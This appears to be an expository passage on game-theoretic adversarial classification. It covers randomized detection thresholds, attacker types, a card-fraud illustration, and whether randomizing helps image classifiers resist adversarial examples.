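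The guarantee also covers an attacker who has watched the defender long enough to learn the probabilities. Security planners often assume such an attacker. Police at Los Angeles International Airport, for example, have used software that chooses random patrols on this assumption. A game in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds is called a Stackelberg game. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the Stackelberg, Nash and min-max solutions coincide in finite two-player zero-sum games. Here, too, all three give the defender the same strategy, so publishing the probabilities would neither hurt nor help the defender. In the game of Lisý and colleagues, by contrast, the defender gained by committing to visible probabilities.

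The drawn threshold must stay secret, however. If the attacker in the worked example learns it, the attacker takes the highest reward below it. That reward is 1 a quarter of the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 3 half the time, so it averages 2.25. The defender's payoff falls to −2.875, which is worse than the −2.5 from the best fixed classifier. An attacker who can send test cases could find a threshold that stays in place all day. The defender can prevent this by drawing a new threshold for every observation, but then two users who behave identically may get different labels.

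The equilibrium analysis has another limit when an attack harms the defender more than it benefits the attacker. The equilibrium strategies stay the same, but Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that adding a term that depends only on the opponent's action can change a player's min-max strategy and the payoff it guarantees. Suppose the attack with reward 2 does damage of 6. The defender's equilibrium payoff falls to −3.125, and it would fall to −5.625 if the attacker always chose this attack. The attacker would lose nothing by doing so, because every attack used at equilibrium still earns 1. A defender who always flagged anything with reward 2 or 3 would never get less than −4.

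The defender also has to know the attacker's rewards, but Korzhyk and colleagues observe that in practice defenders generally do not know them exactly. Suppose the most rewarding attack in the worked example actually earns the attacker 5 and loses the defender 5, but the defender believes the figure is 3. The defender then detects it half the time, which leaves the attacker with 5 − 4 × ½ = 3 and the defender with −3.625. With the correct reward, the defender would always flag this attack, flag the attack with reward 2 a quarter of the time, and get −1.875. Even the fixed rule of flagging only the most rewarding attack would give the defender −2.5. In general, such errors lower the defender's guaranteed payoff by no more than the largest amount by which the defender underestimates a reward.

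## Unknown attackers and the robustness of learned classifiers, from 2019 on

The defender in the 2017 game judges each observation separately and knows what every attack is worth to the attacker. Loiseau has since studied a defender who can wait for more evidence and one who does not know which kind of attacker to expect.

### Waiting for more evidence

In *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019), the defender sees n observations from the same source before deciding whether that source is an attacker. This fits image forensics, where an analyst takes many measurements from one image to detect tampering. The attacker chooses the probability distribution that generates the observations, and this choice reduces the attacker's payoff by an amount that depends on the distribution. At equilibrium, the defender can use a likelihood ratio test, which compares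 how probable the whole sequence is under the attacker's distribution and under an ordinary user's.

When n is large, the defender will probably detect the attacker despite any disguise, so the attacker has little reason to use one. The attacker settles on the distribution it would prefer if detection were no concern, and the defender's errors fall exponentially with n, at the same rate as if the attacker had no other choice. In one simulation, each observation is 0 or 1, and ordinary users produce a 1 half the time. The attacker can produce a 1 with any probability from 0.7 to 0.9 and, detection aside, prefers 0.8. The theory predicts a rate of 0.054, which means that about 13 more observations halve the errors. The simulated rate approached this value as n rose to 300.

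The result assumes that a test aimed at the attacker's lowest-cost distribution also detects the others. Here, such a test flags any sequence with more than about 66 percent ones, which is below everything the attacker can choose. In another simulation, the attacker can go as low as 0.6, and 0.9 has the lowest cost. A test aimed at 0.9 flags only sequences with more than about 73 percent ones, so it would usually miss an attacker who chose 0.6. The attacker now benefits from accepting a higher cost to be harder to detect. The errors fell at a rate of about 0.032 instead of 0.111, so halving them took about 22 more observations instead of 6.

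### When a caught attacker loses the reward

Roussillon and Loiseau returned to single observations but dropped the 2017 assumption that a caught attacker keeps the reward. In their game, an attacker who uses attack vector v gains U_u(v) if undetected and loses U_d(v) if detected, and the two amounts can be unrelated. The defender's loss from a false alarm can also vary with v.

With one kind of attacker, a short calculation gives the best detection probabilities. Suppose the defender is willing to let the attacker earn G on average, but no more. The detection probability π(v) must then satisfy

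U_u(v)·(1 − π(v)) − U_d(v)·π(v) ≤ G

If detection always leaves the attacker worse off, U_u(v) + U_d(v) is positive, and rearranging gives

π(v) ≥ (U_u(v) − G)/(U_u(v) + U_d(v))

Detecting an attack more often than this would only add false alarms, so the defender uses the lowest probability allowed, or zero if the formula gives a negative number:

π(v) = max(0, (U_u(v) − G)/(U_u(v) + U_d(v)))

The defender then only has to choose G. Lowering G reduces losses to attacks but causes more false alarms, and the best value minimizes the total loss from both.

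The 2017 rule is a special case. In that game an undetected attacker gets R(v) and a detected one gets R(v) − c_d, so U_u = R, U_d = c_d − R, and the denominator becomes c_d. The detection probability is then (R(v) − G)/c_d wherever this is positive. In the worked example, c_d = 4 and the attacker earned G = 1, so the detection probability is 1/4 for a reward of 2 and 1/2 for a reward of 3, as before.

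Thresholds are still enough, but they now apply to the detection probability π(v) instead of the reward. The defender picks a random t between 0 and 1 and flags every vector v with π(v) ≥ t. This solves the earlier problem of the tax authority, which had to catch a small evasion 40 percent of the time and a large one 22.5 percent of the time. The authority flags both if t is at most 0.225, and only the small one if t is between 0.225 and 0.4.

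### Several types of attacker

Fraudsters differ in skill and resources, so the same stolen account may be worth more to one than to another. Roussillon and Loiseau therefore allow several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs. The defender knows how common each type is but not which type it faces. It sets a limit G_i on what each type i can earn, works out the detection probability that each limit requires, and uses the highest of these probabilities. With four types, four numbers describe the whole strategy, however many attack vectors there are.

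Limiting what a rare type of attacker can gain reduces the defender's average losses only slightly, but it can cause as many false alarms as limiting a common type, so rare types can gain more. In one simulated game, attacks are numbered from 0 to 100 and ordinary users average 20. One type of attacker prefers high numbers and the other low ones. When the two types are equally common, the type that prefers high numbers uses more rewarding attacks than when it is the only type. The type that prefers low numbers also moves to more rewarding attacks when it makes up only 5 percent of attackers, and it has a further advantage because some of its best attacks look like common ordinary behaviour.

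### Training on labelled cases

The defender can find good limits from a sample of labelled cases, without knowing how common attackers are or how ordinary users behave. Under a given set of limits, each attack of type i in the sample adds G_i to the defender's total loss, and each ordinary case adds the loss from a false alarm multiplied by the case's detection probability. The defender finds the limits with the lowest total by solving a linear program whose size depends on the sample and not on the number of possible attacks.

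This calculation uses past attacks only to measure how common each type is. It ignores their features, whereas naive Bayes learns from them. However, the labels must identify the type of each attack, and the defender must know what every type would gain or lose by imitating each ordinary case in the sample.

Roussillon and Loiseau proved that the chance of missing the exact optimum falls exponentially as the sample grows, although the rate can be very slow. In a simulated bank fraud game with 25,692 possible payments, classifiers learned from samples of 5,000 came close to the optimum on average. They also report near-perfect results from 100 cases in a game with 19 yes-or-no features, four attacker types and random payoffs. That game is an easy test, because with its parameters a defender who flagged nobody would lose only about 2 percent more than the optimum if the four types were equally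 common.

A defender without past data can adjust the limits case by case. After an attack of type i, it lowers G_i slightly. After an ordinary case that it might have flagged, it raises the limit that made flagging possible. Its average loss approaches that of the best single strategy in hindsight, at a rate that does not depend on the number of attack vectors. But the defender has to find out the true label of every case, including the attacks it missed, and the proof relies on attackers responding optimally to every adjustment.

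### The card-fraud illustration

Roussillon and Loiseau applied their training method to 284,807 card transactions made by European cardholders in September 2013, of which 0.172 percent were fraudulent. They kept the amounts of the ordinary payments but replaced the real frauds with a modelled attacker. This attacker can choose any amount A, and gains A if the payment goes through (U_u = A) and nothing if the bank blocks it (U_d = 0). The bank therefore flags a payment of A above G with probability 1 − G/A. Blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of the amount.

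If ℓ is 0.006, the bank flags a 700-euro payment with probability about 0.9, and by the formula the fraudster earns about 70 euros per attempt. If ℓ is 0.074, the probability is about 0.1 and the fraudster earns about 630 euros per attempt.

Raising G by one euro costs the bank one more euro per attack but saves it an average of ℓ euros for every ordinary payment above G. At the best G, these effects balance, and the share of ordinary payments above G is p/((1 − p)·ℓ), where p is the share of transactions that are attacks. About 29 percent of ordinary payments are above the best G when ℓ is 0.006, and 2.3 percent when ℓ is 0.074. If ℓ were below about 0.0017, the bank would do best to block every payment, so a realistic ℓ has to include the cost of losing annoyed customers.

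To limit a fraudster's gain to 70 euros with a fixed rule, a bank would have to block every payment above 70 euros. By randomizing, it can keep the fraudster's average gain to 70 euros while blocking only 30 percent of 100-euro payments and 90 percent of 700-euro payments.

Because the attacks are modelled, the illustration does not test how real fraudsters would respond. The model also leaves out what happens after a failed attempt. A blocked fraudster loses nothing and could try again. Even with a detection probability of 0.9, at least one of ten attempts at 700 euros would succeed about 65 percent of the time. A real bank could suspend the card after the first few attempts.

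### How much the defender must know

The 2021 model partly answers the objection that opponents in security do not know each other's payoffs. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* and abandon equilibrium. Their defender treats the attacker's payoffs and beliefs as random. It simulates many possible attackers, finds the best attack for each, and uses the results to estimate how likely an attacker is to produce what it has observed. It then chooses the label with the higher expected payoff.

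In the 2021 model, the defender does not know the attacker's type, but can use a labelled sample instead of knowing how common each type is. The attacker's beliefs do not matter, because the defender's min-max guarantee holds whatever the attacker does. The defender still needs a complete list of types and the exact payoffs of each.

Adversarial risk analysis can work with vaguer knowledge of payoffs, but it gives each observation a fixed label based on a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, or if attackers learn the rule and adapt, the method guarantees no limit on the damage. The equilibrium approach is therefore safer against attackers who can probe the detector, provided the defender can quantify what the attackers stand to gain.

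### Attacks on image recognition

Much of the research on robust classifiers concerns tasks such as telling cats from dogs in images, which a classifier has to do whether or not anyone attacks it. Roussillon and Loiseau distinguish these tasks from spam and fraud detection, which exist only because there are attackers. A fraudster can choose any payment, and some are worth more than others. But someone attacking an image classifier has to start from a given image and alter it so slightly that people do not notice, producing an adversarial example that makes the classifier fail. In the usual model, every such error counts the same.

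Early work suggested that randomizing helps here too. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied an attacker who pays a small penalty for changing images. They proved that no pair of fixed strategies is stable, and that a random mix of two classifiers can beat any fixed one. The second classifier in the mix is the best response to attacks on the first. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their mix labelled 55 percent of images correctly under attack, compared with 42 percent for a single classifier trained on attacked images. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since such mixes are more vulnerable than first claimed, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) note in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*.

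Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that an approximate equilibrium always exists if both sides can randomize. They motivate randomization with an example in which half the data sit at 0 and belong to one class, while the other half are split between the points −1 and 1 and belong to the other. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. Two fixed classifiers are each wrong every time under attack, but an equal mix is wrong only three quarters of the time. However, a classifier that gave every point the same label would be wrong only half the time, so the example does not show that the defender needs to randomize.

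### When a fixed classifier is just as good

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved in general that with two classes, for every randomized classifier, some fixed classifier is at least as robust. Suppose a randomized classifier labels image x "dog" with probability h(x). The defender could get the same probabilities by drawing a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and answering "dog" whenever h(x) is above t. An attacker who wants the classifier to mistake a cat for a dog changes the image to make h as high as possible. That change is best against every threshold, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing t. The randomized classifier's error rate is therefore no lower than the average for the fixed thresholds, and at least one threshold does at least as well as that average.

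This does not contradict Pinot and colleagues. Their model penalizes the attacker for each change, so knowing which classifier is in use helps the attacker avoid changes that will fail.

The fixed classifier that does as well as the mix may be more complicated than the classifiers in the mix. In an example with four data points, no linear classifier has an error rate below 1/3 under attack, but an equal mix of two linear classifiers achieves 1/4. A fixed rule that combines their answers can do as well, but its boundary isn't a straight line. In the scam-post example, too, mixing partly made up for being limited to linear classifiers.

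### Why unequal rewards matter

The defender in Loiseau's games also draws a threshold at random, but no single attack in those games is best against every threshold. The attacker wants the most rewarding attack that escapes detection, and which attack that is depends on the threshold. Hiding the threshold therefore hurts the attacker, which is why randomizing beat the best fixed threshold in the worked example. In the image problem, hiding the threshold does not hurt the attacker, so randomizing cannot beat the best fixed threshold.

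If all attacks earned the same reward, the 2017 defender would not benefit from randomizing either. The attacker would choose whichever attack was least likely to be caught, so the defender would have to detect all attacks equally often. The defender's payoff would then change linearly with the detection rate, so the best rate would be either 0 or 1.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues found that mixing image classifiers helps only if the attacker can fool each one separately but cannot fool them all with the same change. Classifiers with parallel boundaries never meet this condition, so mixing them does not help. Loiseau's thresholds are similarly nested, since a lower threshold flags everything that a higher one does. Yet when attacks differ in value, the defender needs only to mix these thresholds.

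### More than two classes

With three or more classes, randomizing can help even if all errors count the same. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five data points in a ring, each from a different class. The attacker can move any two neighbours to the same spot, where a fixed classifier can label only one of them correctly. It can therefore protect at most two of the five points, so its error rate is at least 3/5. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels gets each point right half the time, for an error rate of 1/2.

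This cannot happen with two classes. Only points from different classes can conflict over a label, so the classes would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with five points.

Randomizing can help much more when there are many classes. Suppose 100 points each belong to a different class, and the attacker can move any two of them to the same spot, but never three. A fixed classifier protects only one point, while a randomized one gets each right half the time, which lowers the error rate from 99 percent to 50 percent. These are constructed examples, so they do not show how much randomizing would help with real photographs. They also do not justify randomizing a detector that only separates attacks from ordinary behaviour, because it has just two classes. The reasons to randomize such a detector are that some attacks are worth more than others, or that the defender is limited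 in which classifiers it can use.
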